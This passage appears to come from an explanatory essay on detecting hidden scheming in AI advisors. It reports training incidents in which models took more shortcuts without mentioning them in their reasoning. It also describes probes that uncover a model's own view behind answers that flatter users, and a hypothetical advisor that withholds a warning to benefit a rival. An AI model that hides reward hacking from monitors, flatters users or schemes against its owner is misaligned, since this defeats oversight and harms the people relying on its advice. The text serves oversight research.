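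Training can also make the reasoning less revealing. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning as well. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, the model used terms related to such shortcuts 61% less often, but signs of them in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

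Someone who looked only for open admissions could therefore have found at most 89% of the shortcuts at the start of training and at most 64% by the end. The run was small and didn't contribute to any released model. In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about equally often throughout, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline. Google used the incident to illustrate why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

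Anthropic has had the same kind of accident as Google. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview was exposed to the training signal in about 8% of episodes, and that this was at least the second such incident at Anthropic. Anyone using written reasoning in the shop test should first ask the developer whether the model's reasoning was exposed in a similar way.

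A written plan to let the owner run short is therefore strong evidence against an advisor, especially if such plans appear mainly when the advisor has something to gain. The absence of a plan is much weaker evidence in the advisor's favour. If the 30-point shortfall remains, it still needs an explanation, even if the model's reasoning never mentions the rival.

Researchers with access to a model's internal activity can look there for signs that it exploits ignored advice. Pradhan and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read a model's own position from its internal activity while it was answering. Ministral 14B's answers matched users' political leanings almost perfectly, yet a probe identified the side the model had chosen for itself with 88% accuracy, against a baseline of 53%. The researchers could reverse the advice in two of the three models they tried by changing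 the activity that the probes had picked out.

A similar probe might show whether a model represents the coming shortage while it writes "60". That alone wouldn't show a scheme, since an honest but careless advisor could also expect the shortage. A more useful experiment would alter that representation and test whether the warning returns, and whether it returns only when the company has a share in the rival. Outside researchers could try this on models whose developers publish their weights, but for most commercial advisors they would need the developer's help.
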